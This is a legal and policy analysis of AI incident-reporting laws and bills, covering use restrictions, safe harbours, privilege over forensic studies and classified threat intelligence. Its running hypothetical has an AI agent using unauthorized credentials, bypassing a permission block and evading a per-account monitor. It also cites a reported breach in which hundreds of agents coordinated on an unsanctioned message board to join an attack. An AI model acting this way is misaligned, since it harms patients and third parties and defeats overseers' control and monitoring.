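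CIRCIA's ban is more carefully limited than Moran's. It covers information that a government "obtained solely through" a report to CISA, the federal cybersecurity agency. A government that also learned the same fact from a whistleblower or a newspaper may use it. This rule would settle the Illinois problem in the state's favour, because Illinois would have its own copy. Companies will need CIRCIA's ban once the final rule takes effect.

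CIRCIA's ban also does not apply to a government that expressly lets companies meet its own reporting rules by filing with CISA. This exception is fair, because a regulator that gives up its own report can still act on the federal one. Moran's bill has no such exception. If California accepted federal reports in place of its own, as SB 53 may allow, developers would have somewhat less paperwork, but the state could no longer use what they reported to enforce its laws against them. A state that wanted to keep that ability would have to go on requiring a duplicate report.

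### State laws and the FRONTIER Act

In California, the Office of Emergency Services receives incident reports and may pass them to other state agencies. The Attorney General can then use them against a large developer that reported late or failed to follow its own published safety framework, since SB 53 penalises both. If the hospital developer had promised in its framework that its agents would never use credentials nobody had given them, a two-page report that one had done so would come close to proving a violation.

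New York and Illinois also do not restrict how officials use the reports. A developer can legally protect itself to some extent by reporting only the little that California's form requires, but officials then have to find the causes of an incident themselves.

Under the July text of the FRONTIER Act, as introduced in the U.S. House of Representatives, state attorneys general who opt in would also receive the reports and could sue over violations of the bill's transparency and reporting rules. Those rules require developers to comply with their own frameworks, so an incident report could again serve as evidence.

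The bill has rules meant to keep dozens of states from suing over the same mistake. Before suing, a state attorney general must normally notify the US Attorney General, who may join the case. If the federal government has already sued, the state can't sue the same company for the same violation. If the federal government sues later, the state's case stops until the federal one ends.

These limits apply only to lawsuits under the bill. The July text would override state rules aimed at AI developers but leave general laws, including consumer protection laws, in place. An attorney general could therefore opt in, read in a report that an agent had bypassed a permission block, and investigate whether the company had advertised its agents as respecting permissions. Developers would file their reports "confidentially" under the bill, which might require the attorney general to keep the report sealed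 in court but wouldn't obviously prevent its use.

Reports could also influence regulation more directly. The Under Secretary must review the minimum requirements for safety frameworks every year and could order a new independent assessment of the largest developers after an incident. The Under Secretary could also pass a warning to the Secretary of Commerce, who could suspend a model that posed an imminent catastrophic risk. The injury of one hospital patient would not justify a suspension, because it falls far short of the bill's definition of catastrophic risk. A ban like Moran's would make some of these powers harder to use.

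### Other federal proposals

Warner's *Secure Artificial Intelligence Development Act of 2026* (U.S. Senate, 2026) would create a voluntary system for companies, public bodies, civil society groups and academic researchers to submit reports to the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), which mainly writes technical standards. The bill protects the reports from public-records requests and preserves privilege, but does not stop a regulator from using them.

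This omission matters more in a voluntary system, because a company that fears enforcement can choose not to report. NIST's mild reputation might reassure some developers, and the public database would normally leave out the names of those affected. Still, a cautious lawyer would probably advise the hospital developer not to report anything to NIST until the risk of a lawsuit had passed. A researcher who learned of the incident could report it anyway.

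Under another part of Warner's bill, companies that supply AI or related infrastructure to a federal agency cannot be sued for sharing information about foreign threats with the government or with each other. The bill doesn't protect them from lawsuits over the conduct that the information describes. If the developer reported that a foreign group had provoked its agent, nobody could sue it for the report, but the patient could still sue over the injury.

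A broad use restriction would be hard to reconcile with the extensive other powers that the MONITOR Act and the SAFE AI Act draft would give officials. Hashim and colleagues, whose comparison of the bills mentions no such restriction, describe the MONITOR Act as a full licensing system. The licensing office would have difficulty deciding whether to license a developer's next model if it had to ignore incidents involving the last one. The SAFE AI Act would place government evaluators inside AI companies, where they could learn about many failures without a report. It would also make developers liable for unintended actions that their models take against third parties, which could include what the agent did to the hospital.

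Anthropic has circulated a draft bill that would limit enforcement by leaving the decision to block a model to a federal judge. According to Baker Botts' *Anthropic Proposes Its Own AI Safety Bill* (2026), developers would report major safety incidents to the Commerce Department, and only that department could ask a judge in Washington to block a model. It could do so only for a near-term risk of mass casualties or over $1 billion in damage from a biological weapon, a cyberattack or a model that escapes its developer's control. Hashim's *Anthropic's weak AI bill undermines its 'safety first' approach* (2026) adds that the judge would decide "without deference" to the department or to independent evaluators.

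Neither Baker Botts nor Hashim describes a ban on using the reports. The high threshold and the court procedure would protect the developer instead. The department would need the reports more under this draft than under a licensing system, because it would have to prove its case from scratch. The draft would also override some state laws on incident reporting, although Anthropic's head of federal affairs said after criticism that Anthropic would revise the wording on state law.

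The laws and bills with known terms compare as follows.

| Law or bill | Using a report to penalise the underlying conduct | Using reports to write new rules |
|---|---|---|
| California, New York and Illinois AI laws | Not restricted | Not restricted |
| FRONTIER Act, July text | Not restricted | Not restricted |
| Warner's bill | Not restricted | Not restricted |
| AI Incident Reporting Act | Barred against the developer that reported | Unclear |
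| Cybersecurity Information Sharing Act of 2015 | Barred for lawful activities | Allowed for cybersecurity rules |
| CIRCIA | Barred if the government learned the information solely from the report, with an exception | Allowed for cybersecurity rules |

### How enforcers get the facts without a report

The Federal Trade Commission (FTC) has been investigating AI companies since the summer of 2026, although there is no federal incident-reporting law. *FTC issues subpoenas to Anthropic and OpenAI over safety incidents* (CBS News, October 2026) reports that the commission confirmed the subpoenas, which reportedly sought documents on safety incidents, safeguards and privacy policies. *The FTC is demanding Anthropic execs testify in expanding AI safety probe* (Axios, October 2026) reports that the commission demanded testimony from Anthropic executives later that month, and that people at other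 AI companies received similar demands.

The commission is relying on its general power over unfair or deceptive business practices. A practice is deceptive if it is likely to mislead reasonable consumers about something that matters to them. It is unfair if it causes substantial injury that consumers cannot reasonably avoid and that the practice's benefits do not outweigh. To prove deception, the commission would compare what a company told the public with what its employees knew. Internal emails and test results are usually better evidence of that knowledge than a short report that lawyers write after an accident.

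Moran's bill would not stop such an investigation. The FTC could still demand the hospital developer's messages from December and question the engineers who wrote them. The developer would have an argument against this only if the commission had read the federal report first. The commission began this investigation before Congress had passed any reporting duty, so it evidently did not need a federal report to know what to investigate.

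California's lawsuit against OpenAI is further evidence that enforcers can act without a mandatory report. The state sued on 16 November 2026 over the Hugging Face breach, alleging that the attack was a foreseeable result of inadequate safeguards (Los Angeles Times, *California sues OpenAI, alleges it endangered the public by building AI without safeguards*, November 2026). State officials had already said that the breach fell below SB 53's reporting threshold, so the complaint probably does not rest on a mandatory report under that law.

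Much other evidence was available. OpenAI had published its own account in July. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration...*, published in August, found that about 1,200 supposedly isolated agents had communicated on an unsanctioned message board and that about 700 of them had joined the attack. Hugging Face had its own records, and the state can obtain more from OpenAI in discovery. An allegation that the attack was foreseeable depends on what OpenAI knew beforehand, which an incident report might not mention.

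If Moran's bill had been law in July, OpenAI might have had to report the breach to the Commerce Department. California could still have sued, but OpenAI could have argued that particular allegations repeated information from its federal report. The state would then have had to show that it took each of those allegations from OpenAI's public statement, METR or some other independent source. It probably could have, because so much was public. An agency would find this much harder after an incident that nobody outside the company knew about, which is when a report is most useful.

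### GovAI's proposal for a safe harbour

In September 2026, *Improving Frontier AI Incident Reporting Regimes*, from the research organisation GovAI, recommended that governments pilot safe harbours, a more limited form of protection, to encourage candid, early reporting. Unlike a use restriction, a safe harbour would protect only companies that had earned it.

The safe harbour is one of seven proposals in the brief. GovAI would also extend mandatory reporting to near misses and to incidents during training, evaluation and internal use, and require independent investigations of the most serious events. Developers would have to preserve specified data and plan how to fix the problems, and regulators would check that they had done so. The Hugging Face breach is the brief's main example of why current rules are inadequate, partly because EU rules did not require an independent investigation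 of it.

US environmental law offers one model. Under a policy the Environmental Protection Agency adopted in 2000, a company that finds its own violation can avoid the punitive part of a fine if it reports the violation within 21 days, generally fixes it within 60, and meets several other conditions. The agency can still recover any money the company saved by breaking the law. The policy does not cover repeat violations or those that caused serious actual harm.

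A safe harbour on those terms would not help the developer in the hospital case, because a patient suffered a lasting injury. But it could have helped in December, when the developer would have had less reason to keep quiet about its agent's use of stray passwords if it had known that reporting promptly would bring no fine. Officials might then have demanded a fix before the agent reached the hospital. The safe harbour could also ease the problem in Moran's bill by reducing the penalty for a late report when the developer itself admits the delay.

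The environmental policy is harder to apply to GovAI's other proposals. It rewards companies for disclosing what the government did not require them to find, whereas GovAI wants near-miss reports to be compulsory. A government might hesitate to reward a company for obeying the law. The government could make the basic report compulsory and reserve the safe harbour for companies that go further, for instance by handing over the engineer's draft as well as the polished version.

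An enforcement agency could use the logs and staff interviews that the independent investigators collect, even if the safe harbour covered the developer's report. Extending the safe harbour to the investigation would let a company escape penalties for serious misconduct by confessing early to part of it. A sensible rule might protect only what the developer had disclosed before the investigators found it.

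A pilot would also need enough reports to show whether companies had become more candid. California's narrow definition would produce too few, so the pilot would probably have to include near misses. A state's safe harbour would also bind only that state. The hospital developer reported to three states and the European Union, and a safe harbour in one state would not stop the other two or the EU from using the report.

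## Legal privilege after a report is filed

Even without a new statute, the developer can argue that it may withhold its forensic study from the patient. Its outside law firm hired the security company that wrote the study, partly to prepare for a lawsuit, and courts have long let companies withhold material of that kind. But the patient's lawyer could reply that the study was never privileged, because the developer would have needed one whether or not anyone sued. And if the developer gave a regulator a copy, it may have lost any privilege it had.

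### Communications and facts

Attorney-client privilege covers confidential communications that a client and a lawyer exchange to get or give legal advice. It can extend to a consultant who helps the lawyer understand the client's information, such as an accountant who explains a company's books to a tax lawyer. Work product protection covers documents that a party, its lawyers or their consultants prepare because they expect a lawsuit. An opponent can sometimes overcome work product protection, but not attorney-client privilege, by showing a substantial need for the document and no practical way to get the equivalent.

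Neither protects the underlying facts. In *Upjohn Co. v. United States* (1981), the Supreme Court let a drug company withhold what its employees had told its lawyers about payments to foreign officials, but the government could still question those employees about what they knew. In the hospital case, the engineer could refuse to repeat a conversation with the law firm but could not refuse to say what the team knew in December. The server logs existed before any lawyer was involved, and sending them to a law firm does not make them privileged.

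If an engineer sends an early draft of an incident report to the developer's lawyers to ask for legal advice, the developer could claim attorney-client privilege over the draft, even though witnesses must still disclose the same facts in testimony. The filed report is not privileged, because the developer wrote it for officials to read.

### Whether the study was ever privileged

Companies that suffer data breaches have fought for years over whether privilege covers forensic studies of those breaches. *How Privilege Undermines Cybersecurity* (Schwarcz, Wolff and Woods, 2023) lists eight factors that judges have considered, including who hired the investigators, who paid them, what they were asked to do and who read the result. Judges weigh these factors differently, and even leading law firms have wrongly predicted how courts would rule.

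The best-known ruling concerns the bank Capital One, which discovered in July 2019 that a hacker had taken data on about 100 million customers. It hired the law firm Debevoise & Plimpton, and the two hired the security company Mandiant to investigate under the lawyers' direction. When customers sued and asked for Mandiant's report, the bank argued that it was protected as work product.

In *In re Capital One Consumer Data Security Breach Litigation* (2020), a federal court in Virginia ordered the bank to hand over Mandiant's report. To be protected, the report had to have been written when litigation was a real likelihood, and it plainly was. But the bank also had to show that Mandiant would not have written essentially the same report without the prospect of litigation, and it could not. Capital One had kept Mandiant on retainer since 2015 to respond to this kind of event. The new agreement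 described the same services as the old one, except that Mandiant would now answer to the lawyers. The bank first paid from a retainer it had classified as a "business critical" expense.

The court also considered that the report had gone to about 50 employees, the board, an accountant and four regulators. It treated this as evidence that the bank needed the report for business and regulatory reasons. A developer that gives its study to a regulator therefore puts privilege at risk even before anyone argues about waiver, because a judge may infer that the study was meant partly for regulators from the start.

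In the next case, Guo Wengui, a Chinese businessman living in exile, sued his former law firm, Clark Hill, after hackers took his confidential information from the firm in 2017 and it became public. Clark Hill said it had run two investigations, one in which its usual security vendor worked on restoring its systems and another in which a second company, Duff & Phelps, helped its outside lawyers prepare for litigation. It would disclose only the vendor's work.

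In *Wengui v. Clark Hill PLC* (2021), Judge James Boasberg read the Duff & Phelps report privately and rejected this account. No evidence showed that the usual vendor had ever produced findings about the attack's cause, and Clark Hill had said in written answers that its understanding of the attack came solely from its outside lawyers and their consultants. The report also contained pages of advice on improving security, and the firm had shared it with its IT staff and the FBI. Boasberg concluded that Clark Hill had really wanted cybersecurity expertise, so attorney-client privilege did not apply either.

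Rutter's, a Pennsylvania convenience store chain, lost for a different reason. Customers asked for a study by the investigators Kroll and for Kroll's communications with the company. In *In re Rutter's Data Security Breach Litigation* (2021), a federal magistrate judge found that Rutter's had not yet anticipated litigation when it hired Kroll, as the law firm Morrison Foerster (2021) explains. The stated purpose of the work in the contract was to find out whether anyone had broken in and compromised data. Hunton's *Another Court Deems Forensic Investigation Report Neither Privileged Nor Work Product Protected* identifies that wording as one of the main reasons for the outcome.

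Companies have also won such disputes. Target kept a study confidential in 2015 because it had run a separate, unprivileged investigation into how its breach happened. Experian won in 2017 partly because its lawyers had withheld the full report from its internal response team. All these rulings came from trial courts, whose decisions do not bind other judges.

The hospital developer has a stronger argument than Rutter's had, since a lawsuit was likely as soon as a patient suffered a lasting injury. It would have more trouble showing that it wouldn't have commissioned a similar study without the threat of a lawsuit, because it sells the agent to other hospitals and needs to know why the agent got past a permission block. SB 53 also requires a large developer's safety framework to describe how the company identifies and responds to critical safety incidents. If this developer's framework promised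 to investigate the causes of such incidents, the patient's lawyer could cite that promise as evidence that the study was routine.

To improve its chances, the developer could have its own engineers write a study for repairing the product and ask the outside company only what its lawyers needed for the defence. The patient could then get the engineers' study, which is fair, but a company that wanted to keep both studies secret may not like it. California law might also help the developer, because its courts look at the dominant purpose of the relationship between client and lawyer. That test is more generous than the one some other courts apply to each document.

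### Whether a regulator's copy ends the privilege

Suppose the study is privileged, and California officials ask for it after reading the two-page incident report. The developer would like to give them the study and still withhold it from the patient. Lawyers call this "selective waiver", and most courts do not allow it.

In *Diversified Industries v. Meredith* (1978), the federal appeals court in St. Louis allowed a company to share a privileged report with a regulator and still withhold it from others. Diversified, a metals company, had hired a law firm to investigate whether it had bribed other companies' purchasing agents. It gave the firm's report to the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), and a customer that was suing Diversified then demanded the report. The court held that giving the report to the SEC in a separate, non-public investigation was only a limited waiver of privilege.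 It reasoned that a stricter rule might discourage companies from hiring independent lawyers to investigate wrongdoing.

Most appeals courts have rejected selective waiver, which would let a company share privileged material with the government and still withhold it from others. In 2006 the federal appeals court in Denver let shareholders obtain more than 220,000 pages of privileged material that Qwest, a telephone company, had given the Justice Department and the SEC under confidentiality agreements. Qwest argued that companies would stop cooperating with investigators if doing so waived privilege. But Qwest itself had cooperated even though nearly every court to consider selective waiver had already rejected it.

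*In re Pacific Pictures* (2012) matters more in California because it comes from the Ninth Circuit, whose decisions bind federal trial courts there. A lawyer for the heirs of Superman's creators had given privileged documents to federal prosecutors so that they would investigate the documents' theft. DC Comics, the heirs' opponent in a copyright dispute, then requested the documents. The Ninth Circuit held that the disclosure had waived privilege "as to the world at large" (quoted by the law firm K&L Gates). The prosecutors' promise to limit further disclosure did not restore the privilege.

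California's courts reached a similar result in a 2004 case, after the drug distributor McKesson shared its lawyers' report on accounting problems with federal investigators. This precedent may matter more to the patient's case, because state law governs attorney-client privilege for injury claims, even in federal court.

Under the case law, a developer may keep privilege over a document it is forced to hand over. California's Evidence Code provides that a disclosure waives attorney-client privilege only if the holder makes it without coercion. In 2008 a California appeals court found no waiver where companies had given documents to federal agencies under heavy pressure to cooperate. The developer should therefore object to an official request and wait for an order before handing over its study. If it simply attaches the study to a follow-up report, it will struggle to argue that it was coerced.

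Work-product protection is somewhat harder to lose than attorney-client privilege, because disclosure normally waives it only if the recipient is an adversary or is likely to pass the material to one. California's Office of Emergency Services is not obviously an adversary, but it can send incident reports to other state agencies, and the Attorney General can sue developers. Federal appeals courts disagree about whether a confidentiality agreement with an investigating agency can preserve the protection. The court in New York has left open the possibility, while the court in Cincinnati has rejected selective waiver for both work product and attorney-client privilege.

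### Federal Rule of Evidence 502

Congress enacted Rule 502 in 2008, mainly to reduce the cost of checking millions of electronic documents for privileged material before a lawsuit. The rule limits how far a waiver extends, but doesn't settle whether giving a document to a regulator waives privilege.

If the developer waived privilege by giving the study to the Commerce Department, part (a) of the rule would normally limit the waiver to the study. The patient could demand the law firm's private memos about the incident only if the developer had waived privilege intentionally, the memos concerned the same subject, and fairness required reading them with the study. This exception stops a company from disclosing the parts of an investigation that help it and hiding the rest. Part (a) covers disclosures in federal proceedings or to federal agencies, so it would not apply to a study that the developer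 sent to California's emergency office.

Part (d) lets a federal judge order that a disclosure connected with a pending case does not waive privilege, and the order binds every other federal and state court. But a developer reporting an incident usually has no case pending. It could instead make a private agreement with the agency, though under part (e) that agreement would bind only the two of them, and not the patient, unless a court included it in an order.

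An early draft of the rule would have allowed selective waiver for disclosures to federal agencies. The drafters dropped that provision after lawyers' groups objected that investigators would then press companies harder to hand over privileged documents. A developer that wants this protection needs Congress or a state legislature to provide it for a particular kind of report.

### What a non-waiver clause changes

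Moran's AI Incident Reporting Act would preserve a developer's legal privilege after it files a report. Under paragraph (d)(3) of the bill as introduced in the U.S. House of Representatives, submitting information "is not a waiver of any applicable privilege or legal protection", expressly including attorney-client privilege, work product and trade secrets. A developer could give the Commerce Department its forensic study of an incident and still claim privilege against a patient who sues.

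Banks have had similar protection since 2006, under 12 U.S.C. 1828(x). Their supervisors examine them continually and often want to read the banks' legal advice. The law firm Lathrop GPM's *Protection for Privileged Information Disclosed to CFPB Clarified* explains that the clause lets banks make mandatory disclosures without losing their privilege. States have copied the idea, and New Hampshire's version, *Privileges Not Affected by Disclosure* (New Hampshire General Court, 2013), preserves privilege against everyone except the authority that received the information.

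The banking rule preserves a bank's privilege against everyone except the supervisor, so the bank can't use the clause to argue that the supervisor must ignore what it has read. Moran's clause has no such limit. If the Commerce Department used the study to show that the developer had reported late, the developer might claim that its privilege survived against the department too. The department would point to the exception for enforcing the bill's requirements, but that exception limits only the bill's restrictions on use, and the privilege clause is in a different paragraph.

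A non-waiver clause protects only submissions to the authorities it covers. When Congress created the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau in 2010, it did not add the bureau to section 1828(x). The bureau argued that Congress had meant it to have the same authority as other bank supervisors, according to Mondaq's *Dodd-Frank Update CFPB Treatment of Privileged Information*. Banks had reason to want explicit protection, and Congress added the bureau to the section in 2012. Moran's clause covers information submitted "under this section" and still protects it when the Commerce Department shares it with other agencies. But if the developer also sent the study directly to California, the patient's lawyer could argue that that disclosure waived the privilege.

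SB 53 and the RAISE Act contain no non-waiver clause, so the ordinary rules apply.

| Law or bill | Recipient | Effect of submission on privilege |
|---|---|---|
| California SB 53 | Office of Emergency Services | Not addressed |
| New York RAISE Act | Office in the Department of Financial Services | Not addressed |
| AI Incident Reporting Act | Secretary of Commerce | No waiver |
| Warner's bill | National Institute of Standards and Technology | No waiver |
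| CIRCIA | CISA, the federal cybersecurity agency | No waiver |
| 12 U.S.C. 1828(x) | Federal, state and foreign bank supervisors; consumer bureau | No waiver against anyone except the recipient |

A developer that reports an AI incident to New York's Department of Financial Services might be able to argue that section 1828(x) preserves its privilege. The department is the state's bank supervisor, and the section covers information that "any person" submits to such a supervisor in "any supervisory or regulatory process". Read literally, that could include an AI incident report. But a judge might well decide that Congress had only banks in mind, so a careful lawyer would not rely on the argument.

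In California, the initial report poses little risk to privilege, because a company can fill in the state's short form without revealing what it told its lawyers. The risk is greater when officials later ask about the cause. A developer that answers by sending its study may lose the privilege against the patient, insurers, customers and shareholders. It could instead write the officials a separate factual account, but the patient could obtain that account, and it would leave out much of the analysis.

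California's legislature could add a clause modelled on the banking rule. The clause would work for state-law claims, such as the patient's negligence suit. It might not help if somebody sued the developer under a federal statute, because federal courts apply their own privilege law to federal claims.

Even a perfect clause would only preserve an existing privilege. Moran's bill refers to "any applicable privilege", so a judge must first decide whether one applies. If the judge concluded, as in *Capital One*, that the developer would have commissioned the same study for business reasons, the study would not be privileged, and the patient could get it from the developer's own files. The bill's separate bar on material created solely for a report would not cover this study, because the law firm commissioned it partly to prepare for a lawsuit.

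A non-waiver clause may also lead regulators to demand more from developers, because a company that can share legal advice without losing privilege has one less reason to refuse. Bank regulators can interview a bank's in-house lawyers in full and examine their records, according to JD Supra's *What's Privilege Got to Do With It*, whereas privilege usually constrains such interviews in SEC and Justice Department investigations. But NYU's *Banking Regulators' Examination Authority Does Not Override Attorney-Client Privilege* argues that examiners have no power to compel privileged material. For AI, Moran's bill would let the Commerce Department subpoena records relevant to compliance, but it doesn't specify whether these include privileged records.

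### Lawyers who discourage written reports

Schwarcz and colleagues found that lawyers handling cyberattacks often advise against a written report because they can't be sure of keeping it out of court. If no report is written, regulators can't receive one.

The researchers conducted 69 interviews between 2020 and 2022 with lawyers, forensic investigators, insurers, regulators and others. They looked for lawyers at firms that insurers regularly recommend and at large firms known for cybersecurity work, and followed up recommendations from interviewees. At least two of the three researchers attended each interview. They took notes instead of recording, because recording would have made people uncomfortable, and later sent each interviewee a summary to check. They did not interview companies' own general counsel. They acknowledge that such interviews cannot establish how common a practice is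 or exactly what causes it.

All 23 lawyers interviewed said they did not always encourage a final written report. About half said their standard practice was to tell investigators not to write one. One investigator estimated that lawyers asked for a formal report in fewer than 5% of cases. One lawyer received written reports about three-quarters of the time before *Capital One*, and at most about a quarter of the time afterwards.

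When investigators did write a report, lawyers edited it closely. One told them to use "no adjectives, no adverbs". Several kept recommendations out, because a company that received nine and adopted three could face awkward questions after the next breach. Lawyers were also less likely to want a report when the company's security had been especially poor, even though others could learn most from those failures.

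Many lawyers thought a spoken briefing was enough, but most investigators disagreed. Staff leave, and nobody can reliably remember a list of thousands of network addresses. An IT manager who wants money for repairs also has a weaker case without a document to show the board. Some investigators said lawyers garbled technical advice as they passed it on, as in the children's game of telephone.

Regulators mostly received spoken answers too. One said that it rarely obtained reports but often didn't need them to establish a violation. A state insurance regulator had more success obtaining reports because it could threaten to revoke a company's licence. Lawyers also worried that one agency might pass material to another. One lawyer noted that the Federal Trade Commission often asks for anything a company has given to other agencies.

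The same could easily happen after the hospital incident. The security company might explain over the phone that the developer's monitor checked each account separately, and the developer might fix that flaw without recording what the investigators had found. If officials then asked for the study, the developer could truthfully say that none existed. A non-waiver clause would do little to prevent this, because even if sharing a document no longer waived privilege, much of the risk of creating it would remain.

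### Whether studies depend on privilege

Lawyers can reply that many studies exist because of privilege, and that a company will investigate less, or not at all, if it expects its opponents to read every candid finding. Capital One made a version of this argument, calling the order to produce its report "unworkable". It predicted that companies would stop keeping investigators on retainer, or would hire unfamiliar ones after a breach. The U.S. District Court for the Eastern District of Virginia answered that companies could protect a study by using a different vendor, contract or team.

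Capital One was partly right. Several lawyers told Schwarcz and colleagues that they preferred to hire a new security company after a breach, often citing the case, though some investigators said that newcomers lost time learning the client's systems. None of the people interviewed recommended running two parallel investigations to protect confidentiality, which lawyers considered too expensive and unnecessary.

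But companies were still investigating, because they had to find the intruder, restore their systems and tell customers what had been taken, regardless of what a court might later order. By the lawyers' own account, the written record declined. This supports a weaker version of their argument, that uncertain privilege makes studies less useful.

Security work before a breach gives another reason to doubt that companies would stop testing their systems without privilege. Privilege rarely covers routine audits and tests of a company's defences, and lawyers know this. Yet most of the people interviewed thought that companies kept commissioning them, because preventing an attack mattered more than the small chance that an audit would later appear in court. Lawyers did soften some of the language, and a few worried that clients would hold back.

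An AI developer has at least as much reason to investigate as a company that has been hacked, because it built the system that failed and probably wants to sell it again. It also employs engineers who can study the failure, so it depends less on outside investigators. The developer in the hospital case would almost certainly want to know how its agent had created a second account, but it is much less certain that it would let anyone write the answer down.

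Schwarcz and colleagues propose a new privilege that would cover a company's response to a cyber incident, including messages among its technical staff, whether or not a lawyer was involved. Sharing the material with regulators, insurers or business partners would not waive the privilege. In return, companies would have to disclose standard information about the incident, and might also have to preserve forensic evidence, such as server logs, for plaintiffs and regulators to use.

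If a legislature adopted the same bargain for AI, the patient would lose any chance of getting the forensic study but would have a stronger right to the logs and a basic account of the failure. Regulators could read the study. The new privilege would not cover work done before an incident, so the patient's lawyer could still get the team's messages and test results from December.

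## Classified information and sharing within government

The threat note, a federal agency's warning about a foreign group, is the only classified document from the hospital incident. The developer cannot classify anything, so its incident report, drafts and safeguards appendix are unclassified, no matter how dangerous publishing them would be.

### Who can classify information

Executive Order 13526, which President Barack Obama signed in 2009, governs most classified information. An official may classify information only if:

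- the president has given the official that power, directly or by delegation;
- the US government owns the information, produced it, had it produced or controls it;
- it concerns one of eight subjects, which include intelligence activities, weapons of mass destruction and the weaknesses of systems that matter to national security;
- the official can identify or describe the damage to national security that disclosure could reasonably be expected to cause.

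Officials may not classify information in order to conceal a violation of the law or spare an organisation embarrassment.

The second condition keeps most of a developer's work outside the classification system. If the hospital developer tests its agent at its own expense on its own computers, the government neither owns nor produced the results. Receiving a copy probably doesn't give the government control of them either, because the order defines control as the originating agency's power to regulate access to information. Similarly, under federal rules for contractors with clearances, something a contractor developed itself can be classified only if it incorporates classified information the contractor already had, or if the government first acquires a proprietary interest in it.

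The government could classify the results of a test it ran or commissioned. In Executive Order 14409, signed in June 2026, President Trump told the Treasury, the National Security Agency (NSA) and the cybersecurity agency CISA to develop a classified process for measuring models' advanced cyber capabilities, according to McDermott's *New executive order shifts US AI policy toward national security*. If the NSA tested a developer's model this way, the developer's cleared employees might learn of a weakness they could not describe to the uncleared engineers who would have to fix it.

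An intelligence analyst could also combine the hospital report with what the government knows about the foreign group and classify the resulting analysis. The report itself would stay unclassified in the developer's and Illinois's files.

Under the Atomic Energy Act of 1954, data about the design, manufacture or use of nuclear weapons is "Restricted Data" from the moment it exists, whoever owns it, unless the government has declassified it. No official has to decide to restrict it. Lawyers call such information "born secret".

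In 1979 the government used the act against *The Progressive*, a magazine that planned to publish an article on how a hydrogen bomb works. The article's author, Howard Morland, had never had access to classified documents. A federal judge blocked publication, but the government dropped the case after a newspaper printed similar material. No higher court ruled on whether the Constitution lets the government restrict data that private people have worked out for themselves.

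This law could apply to an AI developer that tests whether its model can design a nuclear weapon. A correct answer might be Restricted Data as soon as the model produced it. Testers without the right clearance could not easily tell, because they don't know which details are accurate or secret. Anthropic has worked on such tests with the National Nuclear Security Administration, whose staff know which details are. A developer that had to report a worrying answer to a state would be wise to describe the test in general terms and leave out the answer.

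### Exemption 1 and the state-secrets privilege

If the reporter in Chicago asked the federal agency for the threat note, the agency would cite FOIA's Exemption 1, which covers material that an executive order allows the government to keep secret and that officials have properly classified. A judge may read the document privately, but the courts in Washington usually accept an agency's prediction of harm if it is "logical or plausible". An agency can classify a document even after someone has requested it, as long as a senior official takes part personally and considers each document separately.

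The exemption would do little to protect the incident report. The Commerce Department would first need a basis for classifying a document that a private company wrote about its own product. Classifying the federal copy also would not stop the developer, the hospital or Illinois from discussing what happened.

In a lawsuit, the government can invoke the state-secrets privilege to keep national-security evidence out of court. The leading case, *United States v. Reynolds* (1953), arose from the 1948 crash in Georgia of an Air Force B-29 that was testing secret electronic equipment. The widows of three civilian engineers sued, and the Air Force refused to produce its accident report. The Supreme Court upheld the refusal without requiring any judge to read the report, because there was a reasonable danger that it would reveal something about the equipment.

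About half a century later, a daughter of one of the engineers found a declassified copy of the report. It described an engine fire and maintenance failures, and contained little about the secret equipment. In 2005, a federal appeals court still refused to reopen the case, reasoning that the Air Force might have meant to protect details of how the plane worked. The same problem could arise with AI incidents, because a single report can contain both a real secret and proof of negligence.

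The privilege belongs to the government, so the developer could not use it to keep the threat note from the patient. The developer could, however, alert the agency that wrote the note. The head of the responsible department would then have to consider the matter personally and make a formal claim. If the judge accepted the claim, the case would normally continue without the note.

That could hurt either side. If the developer received the note before the shutdown, the patient would want it as proof that the company had been warned. The developer might want to use it to blame the foreign group. Courts have sometimes dismissed lawsuits because a defendant could not present a valid defence without revealing state secrets. This defence looks too weak to justify dismissal, since the note is about other companies' agents and an ordinary request from a technician set off the hospital's agent.

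### Whether the threat note can go to a state

The developer could not put the threat note, or a paraphrase of it, in its report to New York. People may read classified information only if an agency has approved them, they have signed a non-disclosure agreement, and they need the information for their work. The new AI office in New York's Department of Financial Services may well have nobody who qualifies. If the developer knowingly gave the office the note, it could be committing a crime and could lose access to future warnings.

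Some state officials have clearances. A 2010 executive order set up a programme for them and allows governors to read classified information without a background check. The emergency agencies in California and Illinois also handle homeland security, so they are more likely than New York's office to have cleared staff. Even if the recipient is cleared, the developer would need to send the note through an approved system and should let the federal agency decide who gets it.

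Leaving the note out should not make the state reports incomplete. California's short form does not require intelligence about a foreign group. SB 53 also does not apply where it strictly conflicts with a federal contract or where federal law overrides it.

The developer can still report what it discovered on its own. Suppose its server logs show that outsiders had been sending the agent messages that urged it to look for passwords. The logs are unclassified, and the developer would have had them even without the government's warning. Reporting is harder if engineers searched the logs only because the warning described what to look for, since pointing to those particular messages could reveal what the government knows. The developer could ask the agency for an unclassified version of the warning, which agencies often write for this purpose. It would probably not get one within the 72 hours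 that New York and Illinois allow, so it should file on time and amend the report later.

### Handling rules in the federal bills

Moran's AI Incident Reporting Act would require more than the states do. Under the text introduced in the U.S. House of Representatives, a report must name any known or suspected "threat actor", so the developer might have to include what it learned from the note. The Commerce Department has staff with security clearances, but the developer's report writers may not have them. The developer would probably have to send an unclassified report with a classified annex that only its cleared employees had seen.

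The bill leaves the details to the Secretary of Commerce, who would have 180 days to set up procedures that protect "sensitive, classified, controlled, or security-relevant information". The bill doesn't define "controlled", but the word probably refers to unclassified information that other laws or policies require agencies to safeguard. The Secretary would have the same 180 days to designate the developers that must report. If the designations came first, a company could be required to report before there was an approved way to send secret information.

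The Secretary would have to inform ten members of Congress about certain reports: the Speaker and the minority leader of the House, the two party leaders in the Senate, and the chairs of six committees, including both intelligence committees. The list leaves out the senior minority members of those committees, although the law on covert action includes those from the intelligence committees.

The bill's 48-hour deadline for imminent or continuing risks might apply to the hospital incident, since the same flaw could still affect other hospitals. The bill also sets a 30-day deadline, but as drafted it covers only reports submitted "under paragraph (2)", the paragraph on follow-up reports. Congress might therefore not learn of a less urgent incident until the developer sent more information. The sponsors may have meant paragraph (2) of a different subsection, which lists the reportable events.

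These members could learn classified details, since members of Congress do not need clearances. The Constitution protects them from prosecution and lawsuits over what they say in debate. In 1971 Senator Mike Gravel read aloud from the Pentagon Papers, the classified history of the Vietnam War, at a subcommittee hearing. The Supreme Court later held that he could not be questioned about it. Each chamber can still discipline its members for revealing secrets.

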